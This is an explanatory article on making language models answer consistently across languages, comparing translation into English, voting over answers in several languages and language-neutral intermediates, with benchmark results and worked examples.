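# Combining answers from several languages instead of reasoning only in English

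## What a pivot, a vote across languages and a neutral intermediate are

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Current models learn from writing in many languages, with far more English than any other language, and they reply in whichever language the user writes. This training doesn't ensure that the replies agree across languages, so the same question can get one answer in Spanish and another in Arabic. To address this, researchers have tried reasoning about every question in English, reasoning in several languages and combining the results, and restating the question in something like program code instead of natural language.

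Spain governs Ceuta, a city on the North African coast, and Morocco claims it. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) show a model answering that the city belongs to Spain when asked in Spanish or English, and to Morocco when asked in Arabic. Their full test has 726 questions about 251 disputed territories, in 49 languages. They accept that users may want replies that suit their own culture, but argue that tailoring answers about who holds a territory gives people different "facts" and widens existing divisions.

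Newer models' answers still vary with language, though often only in degree. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate twenty statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language. On a scale from −100 (full agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements) to 100 (full agreement with the pro-Russian ones), the average was −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Answers about history also vary. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models who invented the radio, and the Russian claimant Alexander Popov came up in 85% of the answers in Russian and about half of the answers in other languages.

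Moral questions are the more worrying case for someone who wants a model's values not to depend on language. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) describes a dilemma in which wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and supported them in Chinese. Most safety testing happens in English, and a developer who checked only the English answer would have learned little about what the model tells Chinese speakers. Neither group of users would know that the other got different advice.

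Differences between languages would be less worrying if the model were simply adopting each community's morals, but *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found little sign of that. The study compared the verdicts of 13 models with judgments from native speakers of six languages, and the match was best in English (0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1) and worst in Hindi (0.32). Still, uniform answers are not obviously the right goal. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) reviews studies that treat any difference between languages as an error, and concludes that they assume consistency is valuable without proving it.

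### Chain of thought and self-consistency

Most of the remedies build on chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. For a problem about three boxes of twelve pencils from which five pencils go missing, the model writes that 3 × 12 is 36 and then that 36 − 5 is 31. Each written step becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. Early models needed a cue, such as "Let's think step by step!", to do this. *Cross-lingual Prompting* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reproduces figures showing that Google's PaLM-540B solved 20% of a set of Spanish school problems when it answered directly and 57% when it wrote out its steps in Spanish. The steps need not be in the language of the question. Adding "in English" to the cue is enough to get English steps for a Thai problem.

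Self-consistency runs the chain of thought several times and keeps the most frequent final answer. The runs differ because the model picks each next word partly at random. In *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026) formally define the score of an answer y as the number of sampled chains that end in y, divided by the total number of chains, N. If six chains out of ten end in 31, three in 36 and one in 41, then 31 scores 0.6 and is selected. The method is meant to work because sound reasoning reaches the same answer by different routes, while mistakes lead to different answers. But if the model misreads the question in the same way nearly every time, most chains end in the same wrong answer, and self-consistency returns it. Cross-lingual self-consistency uses the same procedure with chains in different languages, in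 the hope that a misreading in one language will be absent from the others.

### The three procedures

Stripped of their variants, the methods are short:

- English pivot: translate the question into English, reason in English, translate the answer back into the user's language.
- Vote across languages: translate the question into k languages, answer it in each, combine the k answers into one and return that in the user's language.
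- Language-neutral intermediate: convert the question into a form that belongs to no natural language, solve it there, render the result in the user's language.

A pivot can translate the question into English, using either an outside translation system or the model itself (self-translation). In a weaker version, the question stays as the user wrote it and only the chain of thought is in English. Li, Kang and De Bie measured the effects of the question's language and the reasoning language separately by giving nine models dilemmas in English and Chinese and telling them to reason in English or Chinese, in all four combinations. On dilemmas from an English-language forum, changing the reasoning language moved the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator by 7.2 percentage points on average, while changing the language of the dilemma moved it by 3.5. At least for this pair of languages, reasoning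 in English over an untranslated question would deal with the larger effect but leave the smaller one.

A vote also requires choosing which languages take part and which aggregation rule turns their answers into one. The rule may be a plain majority, a weighted vote in which some languages count for more, or a judge model that reads the candidate answers and picks one. Answers that mean the same thing must be grouped before they are counted. This is easy for numbers, but "Spain" and "España" have to be put under one label, and longer answers usually need a model to decide whether two of them mean the same thing.

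*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) fits the pivot and the vote into one scheme, which is to choose a set of languages, run a chain of thought in each, and apply an aggregation rule. The pivot is the case where the set contains only English, so there is nothing to aggregate. In this scheme, many of the arguments between supporters of the two methods are about how many languages to include and which ones.

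A neutral intermediate is a form that looks the same whatever language the problem was written in. For the pencil problem, it could be the expression 3 * 12 - 5, which a calculator can finish. For a fact, it could be a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (Bach, BirthCity, Leipzig). For questions about what follows from what, it could be formal logic. If the problem is in Thai, a model still has to read the problem to write the expression, and it can misread the Thai just as it can when it translates.

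Some researchers look for the neutral form inside the model, in a shared vector space where the same list of numbers would stand for a meaning whichever language the text was in. Matching answers across languages do not prove that a model has such a space. In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) altered small models to give a false answer to a factual question in one language, then checked whether the models gave the same false answer in others. The false answer rarely carried over between languages such as Chinese, Japanese, Hebrew and Arabic, even though most of the models were fairly consistent across those languages, so the models seem to have held separate copies of the fact that happened to agree.

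### Accuracy, consistency and invariance

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. When there are several candidate answers, it can be measured in two ways, and *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports both. Oracle accuracy (Acc@k) counts a question as solved if at least one of the k answers is correct. Vote accuracy (Vote@k) counts it only if the most common answer is correct. If four languages return 31, 36, 36 and 41 for the pencil problem, it counts towards oracle accuracy but not vote accuracy, because 36 is wrong. Oracle accuracy is therefore the highest accuracy that choosing among the k answers can reach, and reaching it would require knowing which answer to pick.

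Cross-lingual consistency is the share of language pairs in which the answers to one question agree, whether or not they are correct. For Ceuta there are three pairs, and only Spanish and English agree, so consistency is one third. The measure is used to assess invariance, which means giving the same answer to the same question in every language. A score of 100% on a test is evidence of invariance only for the languages and questions in that test.

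A model can be consistent across languages and still be useless. If it replies "Paris" in every language whenever someone asks for the capital of a country other than France, its answers are perfectly consistent and always wrong.

Real models can lean somewhat in this direction. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tested leading models on 48 Swiss referendums in the country's four national languages. In German, Grok 4.20 voted No on 45 of them, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. A model that did this in all four languages would score high on consistency even though its answers barely depended on the question. But a model that favors No in one language may not do so in the others. Mistral Large voted No on 40 of the 48 in German, yet its consistency was the lowest of the group at 50%, compared with 98% for GPT-5.4.

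Scores from different studies are not always comparable. A test that requires the same answer in all four languages is stricter than a count of agreeing pairs. If one of the four answers differs, half of the pairs still agree, but the stricter test records a failure. Ifergan and colleagues instead measure the chance that a model that answers a factual question correctly in one language also does so in a second, so shared mistakes don't raise the score. The choice of questions also affects the scores. *ECLeKTic* (2025) points out that a model may have learned a famous fact separately in a dozen languages, and will then look consistent without having transferred any knowledge between them.

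Two correct answers to a factual question must agree, so a method that makes a model more accurate will also make it more consistent. Diskind and colleagues separate the two effects by sorting pairs of answers into three groups: both correct, one correct and both wrong. Suppose that under the old method the groups make up 50%, 20% and 30% of pairs, and that a third of the both-wrong pairs share the same wrong answer. Consistency is then 50 + 10 = 60%. If a new method shifts the groups to 60%, 20% and 20%, and a third of the both-wrong pairs still agree, the gain in accuracy alone would raise consistency to about 67%. Only an increase beyond 67% would be a separate gain in consistency. Moral and political questions often have no agreed correct answer, so researchers cannot make this correction and may be able to measure only consistency.

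Four test sets recur in this literature:

- MGSM: 250 school mathematics problems, which people translated from English into ten other languages.
- GPQA: graduate-level science questions, with human translations that bring the total to 17 languages.
- ECLeKTic: questions about facts that have a Wikipedia article in only one of twelve languages.
- CLIKE: about 35,000 general facts in 13 languages, posed as sentences with the last part missing.

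### If translation were perfect

If translation lost nothing, the Spanish, English and Arabic questions about Ceuta would all become the same English sentence, and a model running without randomness would give every user the same answer. A vote over a fixed set of languages would also give the same result whatever language the user started from, because the question would be translated into the same k versions and get the same k answers. Both methods would be invariant to the user's language by construction, however erratic the underlying model.

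The set of languages needs to be fixed because a vote that adds the user's own language can come out differently for different users. The same is true of a method that lets the model choose its languages afresh for each question, an option that Diskind and colleagues study. They also write the model's instructions in the user's language, even when telling it to go through English, so their version of the pivot retains a trace of the original language.

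Both methods would pass this idealised test, so the choice between them depends on other factors. One is translation errors, which let the user's language affect the answer again. Another is which answer the method settles on. A pivot through English would give every user the verdict that condemns the wealthy parents, while a pivot through Chinese would support them just as uniformly. For Ceuta, a vote among Spanish, English and Arabic gives the city to Spain by two to one, but a vote between Spanish and Arabic alone is a tie, so the outcome depends on the designer's tie-breaking rule. The methods also differ in computation, since a pivot needs one chain of thought per question and a vote over k languages needs k. For Diskind and colleagues, a 13-language vote on about 18,000 questions meant some 234,000 chains.

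## The case for translating everything into English

English dominates the training data, so it is the obvious choice for a model that reasons in only one language. Supporters of translating every question into English argue that models usually reason best in English, that reasoning in one language takes less compute and is easier to check than reasoning in several, and that people who ask the same question should get the same reasoning whatever language they speak.

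There is good evidence that models, at least mid-sized ones, reason best in English. In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) had freely downloadable models answer the same questions once by reasoning in English and once by reasoning in the language of the question. They set the language by starting the chain of thought with a phrase like "Ok, let me think step by step" in that language. On the school problems in MGSM, English reasoning generally gave more correct answers, and its lead was widest in languages with little training text. The lead was much larger on 198 science questions from GPQA. Accuracy also varied less across languages when the models reasoned in English.

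Training can shrink this advantage. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained small models to reason either in English or in the language of the question. The English versions led by only 1.3 to 4.1 points on average in languages that the training covered, though by more in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. Stronger models also have less to gain from translation into English. In *mmPISA-bench*, Sapenov and Savelka (2026) gave two leading models 25 questions from PISA, the international test for 15-year-olds, in 43 languages. With the most reasoning allowed, GPT-5.1 scored 96.8% in English and 95.7% on average across all the languages, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100% and 96.6%. But the questions are fairly easy, and the 43 languages don't include Swahili, Bengali or Yoruba.

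Translating everything into English would make a model easier to check, even if reasoning in English were no more accurate. Safety tests run in English would cover the same reasoning that produces answers for Chinese or Thai users. If a developer decided that the model was too harsh on the wealthy parents in the paternity-test dilemma, one correction would apply in every language. The drawback is that users who don't read English couldn't follow the reasoning behind their answers, which is one reason Saji and colleagues want models to reason in the user's language.

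### Three ways into English

The oldest approach is to translate the user's text into English with a separate system, such as Google Translate or Meta's NLLB, and give the language model only the translation. This helps when the model barely knows the user's language, but the model can't check the translation for mistakes because it doesn't receive the original.

Early gains from translating into English could have come from English itself or from the translator, which had learned from large collections of paired sentences that the language model lacked. *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2023) separated the two by introducing self-translation, in which the model translates the input into English itself before answering. Across five tests, this raised the average score of the largest version of Meta's LLaMA in the study from 43.1% to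 46.6%. Since no outside system was involved, the model was capable of more than its answers in other languages suggested. Translations from NLLB, a dedicated translation system, still gave better results, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Self-translation also takes extra time, and it fails when the model understands the original language poorly, because its misreadings carry over into the English. All five tests were human translations, which may have made them unusually easy to translate back into English.

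The lightest route is to leave the question untranslated and have the model reason about it in English. The model then sees the original names and exact wording, but it still has to understand them. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) compared English reasoning with reasoning in the language of the question and found no significant difference for Twi, a language of Ghana, most likely because the models did so badly either way. A developer also has to ask for English explicitly. When Sapenov and Savelka gave no instruction about language, Claude reasoned partly in Russian about questions in Kazakh, which they noticed only because one of them reads both languages.

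Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Translation All You Need?*, tried all of these routes on GPT-3.5, a model that is now long out of date. Its scores on MGSM were:

| Route | Six high-resource languages | Four low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| No English: reasoning in the user's language | 65.1% | 27.1% |
| English reasoning on the untranslated question | 70.5% | 47.1% |
| Self-translation and solution in one prompt | 70.4% | 50.1% |
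| Outside translation with NLLB | 65.6% | 54.1% |
| Outside translation with Google Translate | 74.7% | 72.7% |

Every method that used English helped a great deal in the low-resource languages. The choice of translator mattered there almost as much as the decision to use English, since Google Translate beat NLLB by nearly 19 points. In the high-resource languages, translating with NLLB was hardly better than not using English.

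### What goes missing in translation

With perfect translation, a pivot would score the same on MGSM in every language. Bu and Feng (2026), in *Language on Demand, Knowledge at Core*, report how far a real one falls short. The paper is mainly about XBridge, a system that joins a translation model to a language model, and uses an ordinary pivot as a baseline. The pivot translates each question into English, gives it to a copy of Qwen2.5-7B they trained on English maths problems, and translates the result back. They compared it with a copy they trained on problems in all ten languages, which answers directly.

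| Language of the question (MGSM) | English pivot | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 74.4% | 66.4% |
| German | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Russian | 63.2% | 60.0% |
| Chinese | 62.8% | 67.6% |
| Spanish | 62.4% | 59.6% |
| French | 60.4% | 58.4% |
| Japanese | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Swahili | 58.4% | 48.4% |
| Thai | 44.0% | 62.8% |
| Bengali | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 59.1% |

The pivot's scores range from 43.2% to 74.4%, so users of this system would not all get the same reasoning. The pivot and the direct method tie on average, but the pivot is nearly 19 points worse in Thai. It also ran at little more than half the speed of the direct method, which is slow for a method meant to save compute, though a ten-language vote would still use more.

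Some of the spread comes from the test rather than the translator. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found mistakes in MGSM's human translations, such as "Tuesday" changed to "Thursday", and in how testing software picks the final answer out of a reply. Both kinds of error exaggerate the differences between languages.

The same difficulty affects estimates of how often translation causes a wrong answer. Saji and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to classify the wrong answers that one model gave on MGSM when it reasoned in English. It classified 77% of them in low-resource languages and 30% in high-resource ones as caused by mistranslation. These figures are rough, because human annotators agreed with the classifications on about three quarters of a sample. They are also shares of the errors, and reasoning in English produced fewer errors overall.

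Their example is a Hindi problem about Mike, who has five pen pals and drops two. The others each send him two five-page letters a week, he writes back the same amount, and a page takes him six minutes. Reasoning in Hindi, the model multiplied 3 people by 2 letters, 5 pages and 6 minutes to get 180 minutes, or 3 hours, of writing a week, which is correct. Reasoning in English, it took the Hindi to mean that Mike sends two letters in total, and answered 2 hours. But the Hindi text was machine-translated from English and had already lost some of the meaning. It puts the word for "each" next to "week", so the model's reading was reasonable.

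Translation tends to be worst in the languages whose speakers most need it. *M-GATE* (2026) had models translate text into 29 languages and back, and the quality of the result correlated strongly (0.86) with each language's share of web text. Even so, a flawed translation can be much better than none. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), a Llama model judged 18% of claims correctly in Romanian, 51% after machine translation into English, and 80% in the English originals. A Qwen model gained much less from translation, going from 34% to 43%.

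### Choosing between English and the user's language

If translation helps some questions and harms others, a system could decide case by case. To test this, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *No One Fits All*, first compared six fixed ways of prompting Llama 3.3 70B on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, in ten languages from Chinese and Spanish to Sinhala and Yoruba. Self-translation averaged 84.0%, English reasoning on the untranslated question 83.7%, and answering in the user's language 75.4%. Two more prompts told the model to plan a strategy before solving the problem. The one with English instructions scored 84.0%, and the one with instructions in the user's language scored 75.4%. The sixth prompt let the model decide whether to translate and scored 82.8%, lower than always translating.

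English's lead of more than eight points is misleading because much of it comes from Korean. Llama scored 36.7% when it answered in Korean and 86.6% when it translated the Korean into English first. A fault in the plain Korean prompt, or in extracting the answers, seems more likely than Wu and colleagues' suggestion that the training data contained very little Korean. The same model scored 77.6% with the planning prompt in Korean, and DeepSeek-V3.1, an unrelated model, scored almost the same as Llama with the plain Korean prompt. Without Korean, self-translation leads by about four points. Most of that lead comes from the low-resource languages. Yoruba rises from 45.2% to 64.0%, while Chinese, Spanish and German change by less than a point.

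Wu and colleagues also sorted the questions by how well the model had translated them. For DeepSeek, self-translation added 14 points on the worst-translated tenth and 9 points overall. The gain was larger on the worst translations because they come mostly from low-resource languages, where the model does even worse without English. Translating into English helps when translation errors reduce accuracy less than reasoning in the user's language would. That may also explain the Thai result in Bu and Feng's table, because their direct model had been trained on thousands of Thai maths problems and so had less to gain from English.

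The router is a small classifier, separate from the language model. For each question, the language model answers once in the user's language and once through self-translation. The classifier compares the two answers on features such as fluency, vocabulary and the number of words each shares with the question, and picks one. Wu and colleagues trained it on a tenth of the exam, using only questions where exactly one of the two answers was right. With DeepSeek, the router scored 82.3%, against 81.7% for always translating. Picking the right answer whenever there was one would have scored 88.3%, so the router gained 0.6 of the 6.6 points available. It gained between 0.2 and 0.5 points on four other tests.

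The router is a poor choice for anyone who wants uniform answers. It needs two answers to every question, so it loses much of the efficiency of translating everything into English. It also sends most Yoruba questions through English while answering many Chinese ones in Chinese, so two users who ask the same question in different languages may again get different reasoning.

### Objections and replies

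Translation can remove what a question is about. Liu and colleagues give the example of a Swahili exam question about a proverb, which a model can't answer once the proverb has become a plain English sentence. Translation can also give a name a spelling that the model has rarely encountered. Such cases may be common. When Liu and colleagues sampled real conversations with ChatGPT, GPT-4o classified 30% to 74% of the requests, depending on the language, as needing local cultural knowledge. GPT-3.5 gave better replies to the original requests than to translated ones in Japanese, Chinese and Spanish, though Llama 2, whose training was more heavily English, did better with translation in every language. Slang and other informal text can also be hard to translate. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Qwen3.5 scored 88 for translating scientific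 text into another language and back, but 45 for informal text. Gemini 3 Flash scored 86 and 80, so better translators may largely remove this problem.

Supporters can point to Wu and colleagues, who scored the culturally sensitive questions in Global-MMLU separately. With Korean again excluded, self-translation added about five points on those questions and about three on the rest, so culture didn't seem to be an obstacle. However, the exam was originally written in English, so its questions are unlikely to depend on knowledge such as the meaning of a Swahili proverb. Supporters have a better reply, which is that a model can reason in English while still reading the original text. When Liu and colleagues tested Qwen1.5, a model strong in Chinese, on Chinese questions, this approach had the best average of the methods tested, slightly ahead of using Google Translate.

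Some facts are recorded only in another language, so reasoning in English may have nothing to draw on. Diskind and colleagues found that pivoting to English still improved recall of such facts by 9 points over answering directly, while letting the model choose a language based on where the fact came from improved it by 15. Results depend on the set-up. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) used separate prompts to translate the question, recall the fact and translate the answer back, and recall stayed poor because errors built up across the steps.

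Moral vocabulary is the hardest case, because a translation can match the dictionary definition and still change the question. Suppose a Chinese woman asks whether it would go against *xiào* to refuse to take over her father's shop. *Xiào* is the duty that children owe their parents, including care, respect and some deference. If the question becomes whether refusing is "disobedient", the answer is yes almost by definition, but if it becomes whether refusing is "disrespectful", the answer depends on how she tells him. "Filial piety" is the standard translation, but few English speakers use the phrase about their own families, and the model may respond with an account of Confucian ethics when she wanted advice.

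Li and colleagues found a related problem when they sorted moral considerations into the categories of a standard questionnaire. The "Authority" category covered both *xiào* and *zhōng*, which is loyalty to institutions, so the woman's duty to her father could not be distinguished from an employee's duty to a boss. Splitting the category in two consistently improved predictions of the models' verdicts.

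If *xiào* were left untranslated, the model would see the word but still reason about it in English. Farid and colleagues found that fairness features more strongly in models' English moral reasoning than in their reasoning in other languages, so translating everything into English might spread that emphasis to users of every language. Supporters answer that reasoning in the local language doesn't reliably produce local morality either, as the poor match between models' Hindi verdicts and those of Hindi speakers suggests. On dilemmas from a Chinese source, all 13 models that Li and colleagues tested blamed the narrator less often than the human annotators had, and most moved further from the human rate when they worked in Chinese. These are only overall rates, so the models could still have agreed with the annotators on more individual cases in Chinese.

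## The case for voting over answers from several languages

An English pivot commits the designer to one language, and English isn't always the best choice, even in maths. *Cross-Lingual Consistency* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested two small maths models on CMATH, a set of Chinese school problems, in Chinese and in a machine translation into English. Each model used self-consistency, with ten answers per problem. DeepSeek-Math scored 85.8% in Chinese and 77.3% in English, while Qwen2.5-Math scored 83.8% in Chinese and 87.5% in English. If a vote includes both languages, the designer doesn't need to know which one suits the model. Supporters of voting also make the stronger claim that different languages lead a model into different mistakes, so a majority can be more accurate than the best single language.

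### From one question to several votes

Qin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 as cross-lingual self-consistent prompting. It uses no outside translation system and no extra training. For a Thai version of the pencil problem, with German as the first reasoning language, the steps are:

1. An alignment prompt tells the model to act as an expert in understanding Thai, gives it the problem, and ends with "Let's understand the task in German step-by-step!"
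2. A solving prompt tells it to act as an expert in arithmetic in German and to solve the problem it has just understood.
3. A last instruction asks for the result in the form "Answer: [num]", so that a program can find the number.
4. The program repeats all this with other languages in place of German and returns the most frequent number.

The method gives each language one vote and returns the answer with the most votes. If Fₜ is the answer reached in language t, this is the answer f with the largest value of Σₜ 1(Fₜ = f), where 1(…) equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't.

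The alignment prompt does more than produce a translation. Qin and colleagues examined 200 replies to it and found a complete translation in only 24%. About half restated the problem and added things the model had inferred from it, and about half already contained a first attempt at a solution. The two prompts also have to be separate, since accuracy fell by 10.4 points on average when the researchers joined them into one message.

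On MGSM, averaged over ten languages, GPT-3.5 scored 68.4% when Google translated the questions into English, 70.6% with the two prompts and English as the only reasoning language, and 76.7% with the vote. The vote beat Google's translation in every language except Telugu, where it scored 52.0% against 58.0%. One likely reason is that every answer in the vote starts from the same Telugu text, which the model may misread whichever language it then reasons in.

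The method also did well on XCOPA, a test of common sense in which the model picks the more likely of two causes or effects. Average accuracy over 11 languages was 92.7% with the vote, compared with 83.5% with translation into English and 97.6% for people. In Quechua, a language of the Andes, accuracy was 50.0% with translation, the same as guessing, and 85.8% with the vote.

These comparisons favor the vote because they set several answers against one. The vote's lead over ordinary self-consistency on MGSM was about 4.5 points. Qin and colleagues also added languages one at a time, in order of their share of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. Accuracy rose as they added languages with more than 4% of the text and fell as they added smaller ones. The paper's text doesn't list the languages used in the main experiments, which makes the results harder to reproduce.

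### Putting answers into a common form

Grouping matching answers before counting votes is fairly easy with numbers, although the same number can be written in several ways. Japanese and Chinese texts sometimes use full-width digits, and they have a unit for ten thousand, so 3万 means 30,000. A German speaker may write 1.234 where an English speaker writes 1,234. Models also add currency signs, asterisks and brackets. A program can handle these differences by extracting each number, converting it to ordinary digits and comparing the values.

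Skipping this step can mostly harm one language. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (Zhou, Jiang and Zhou, 2026) studied programs that mark a model's answers during training by comparing them with the right answer character by character. Such a program rejected 64% of the correct answers that Qwen3-8B gave in Japanese, but 12% of those in English and 7% in Chinese. Nearly all the rejected Japanese answers were in angle brackets, as in <18>. If a vote used the same comparison, a Japanese <18> and an English 18 would count as different answers, so most correct Japanese answers would not add to the right answer's total. Removing everything except the number would have made the program accept about 95% of the rejected answers. On a smaller set of problems, a prompt that asked for a bare number almost eliminated the difference between languages.

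Yu and colleagues ran into a similar problem. They took a majority vote over ten English answers from the same model on MGSM, and the score was 71.6% with one program for extracting the answers and 88.0% with another. Chinese looks better than English for this model with the first program but worse with the second. The 16.4-point difference between the two scores is far larger than most of the gains that researchers report for voting across languages.

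Votes are much harder to count when the answers are free text. Yu and colleagues suggest turning each answer into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), grouping the vectors that lie close together, and returning the answer nearest the centre of the largest group. They also suggest letting a language model decide, but they tested neither idea because all their questions were mathematical. Diskind and colleagues used factual questions and tested a "minority-aware" rule alongside the majority vote. Such a rule is attractive because, when only Japanese sources record a fact, a correct answer in Japanese may be outvoted by guesses in a dozen other languages.

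When a question asks for advice, the result can depend on how the judge model groups the answers. Suppose a model responds in five languages to the case of the wealthy parents who want a paternity test. It condemns the parents in two languages, supports them in two, and replies in the fifth that they went too far but had reason to worry. The majority is three to two against the parents if the judge model groups the fifth answer with the critical ones, and three to two for them if it groups it with the supportive ones. The final reply would not show that the outcome depended on this grouping.

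### Why a majority can be better than its members

The statistical argument for voting goes back to the jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when several voters choose between two answers, each voter has the same probability of being right, and their mistakes are independent. If that probability is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and adding voters pushes the majority's accuracy towards 100%. If it is below one half, adding voters pushes the majority's accuracy towards zero.

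With five voters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are:

- Exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- Exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- All five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The sum is 0.837, so the group is right 84% of the time. Eleven such voters would be right 92% of the time. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, five of them give a correct majority 32% of the time and eleven only 25%. This is one reason to be wary of adding languages in which the model performs poorly.

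Voting helps weak voters more on maths problems than the theorem implies, because wrong votes can be split among many answers. Suppose again that five voters are each right 40% of the time, but that no two ever give the same wrong answer. Two correct votes are then enough to win, so the group is right at least 66% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, where all the wrong votes go to the same answer, it would be right only 32% of the time. Real mistakes on maths problems fall between these two cases, since some wrong answers are more likely than others.

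The theorem also assumes that the voters are equally good, but models are not equally accurate in every language. If one voter is right 90% of the time and four others 60% of the time, a majority on a two-way question is right about 79% of the time. If a model is much more accurate in English than in the other languages, a vote could therefore make answers worse for people who would otherwise have had an English answer, while improving them for everyone else.

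Independence is the most doubtful assumption. All the votes come from one model with one set of training data, so real gains should be smaller than these figures. The theorem also applies only to questions that have a right answer. A majority verdict on the wealthy parents is just the model's answer in most of the chosen languages, and Condorcet's argument is no reason to think it more likely to be correct.

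### What two languages add, and what eleven add

Yu and colleagues report that voting across Chinese and English beat ordinary self-consistency on CMATH by 9.5, 6.5 and 6.0 points for their three models. In each case, however, the comparison is with the model's weaker language. Their full results, with ten answers per problem throughout, were:

| Model | Ten answers in Chinese | Ten answers in English | Five in each |
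|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 85.8% | 77.3% | 86.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.8% | 87.5% | 90.3% |
| Gemma2-9B | 82.7% | 77.5% | 83.5% |

The mixed vote beat the better language alone by 1.0, 2.8 and 0.8 points. These gains are small, but they appeared in all three models and required no additional answers. Even DeepSeek-Math improved, although its individual English answers were right only 50% to 55% of the time. Adding such inaccurate answers could easily have lowered the result, so the wrong ones were probably scattered enough to do little harm.

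Gemma2 on MGSM is a cleaner test because its single answers were about equally accurate in Chinese (69.4%) and English (69.5%). Voting over ten Chinese answers scored 75.2%, over ten English answers 71.6%, and over five of each 77.6%. These figures come from the stricter of the two extraction programs, so the differences between them matter more than their absolute values.

With the other program, one answer in each of MGSM's eleven languages scored 90.8%, against 88.0% for ten answers in English. Taking ten answers in each language, 110 in all, raised the score only to 91.6%. Yu and colleagues then tried every combination of languages. The best was Chinese, English, Bengali, Spanish, Russian and Thai, which averaged 92.1%, compared with 91.3% for all eleven. Their headline gains of 4.1 to 18.5 points on MGSM come from comparing this best combination with each language alone.

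The combination was chosen and scored on the same 250 questions, so some of its lead is luck. The difference between 92.1% and 91.3% is two questions. The best set of three languages (Spanish, Russian and Swahili) scored slightly higher than the best pair (English and Russian), so a vote can do well without English.

### Other ways to get different answers

Voting helps only when the answers differ, and asking in several languages is just one way to vary them. *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Lai, Zhang and Nissim, 2025) compares changing the order of the worked examples in the prompt, having the model rephrase the question, and asking the question in eight languages. It tests these methods on twelve models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

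On MGSM, the eight-language vote beat a single English answer for nine models, tied for one and lost for two: Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy fell from 80.8% to 78.8%, and Ministral 8B. On MATH500, a harder set of competition problems that the researchers machine-translated from English, the vote helped all twelve models. Qwen2.5-72B gained the most, with accuracy rising from 63.2% to 75.2%.

Voting over eight English answers, with the worked examples in different orders, also scored 75.2%, so the twelve-point gain is weaker evidence for using several languages than it looks. On MATH500, the language vote beat the reordered English prompts for five of the twelve models, lost for six and tied for one. In this comparison, most of the benefit comes from voting itself.

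Another comparison in the same study is more favorable to using several languages. Lai and colleagues combined the methods in pairs. Rephrasing the questions and reordering the examples gave twelve answers, all in English. Rephrasing the questions and using other languages also gave twelve. The combination with other languages did better on MATH500 for ten of the twelve models, averaging about 61% against 59%. On MGSM it did better for nine models and tied for three. This may be because reordering the examples hardly changes the answers, which agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. Answers in different languages agreed least, so they added more new information to a vote that already included several English answers.

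The researchers also compared the language vote with self-consistency in English, giving each the same number of samples. With Llama 3.1, the language vote scored slightly below self-consistency. With Qwen2.5, it overtook self-consistency once there were at least 16 samples, or two per language. So whether languages are worth adding seems to depend on the model and on how many answers the designer can generate.

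### One vote by hand

Lai and colleagues reproduce a set of answers from Qwen2.5-72B that shows how a vote is supposed to correct a mistake made in English. The question asks how many hours a student called Kimo spends in class over 16 weeks if he has three one-hour classes on each of three days and two two-hour classes on each of two days. He has 9 + 8 = 17 hours a week, or 272 over the 16 weeks. In English, the model did not count the three days of one-hour classes separately, reached 10 hours a week and answered 160. In Bengali it made a similar mistake, reached 7 hours a week and answered 112. In the nine other languages it answered 272.

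The table uses five of those languages and weights each vote in three ways: equally, by the model's MGSM accuracy in that language, and by a value based on the odds of being right, which is explained below.

| Language | Answer | Equal weight | Accuracy as weight | Log-odds as weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 160 | 1 | 0.932 | 2.6 |
| Bengali | 112 | 1 | 0.880 | 2.0 |
| French | 272 | 1 | 0.804 | 1.4 |
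| Telugu | 272 | 1 | 0.688 | 0.8 |
| Swahili | 272 | 1 | 0.660 | 0.7 |
| **Total for 272** | | **3** | **2.152** | **2.9** |

The correct answer wins each time, even though English and Bengali, the two most accurate languages, both gave wrong answers. With equal weights, the correct answer gets three votes and the other two get one each. With votes weighted by accuracy, it scores 2.152, against 0.932 for the English answer and 0.880 for the Bengali one. The last column is much closer, at 2.9 against 2.6.

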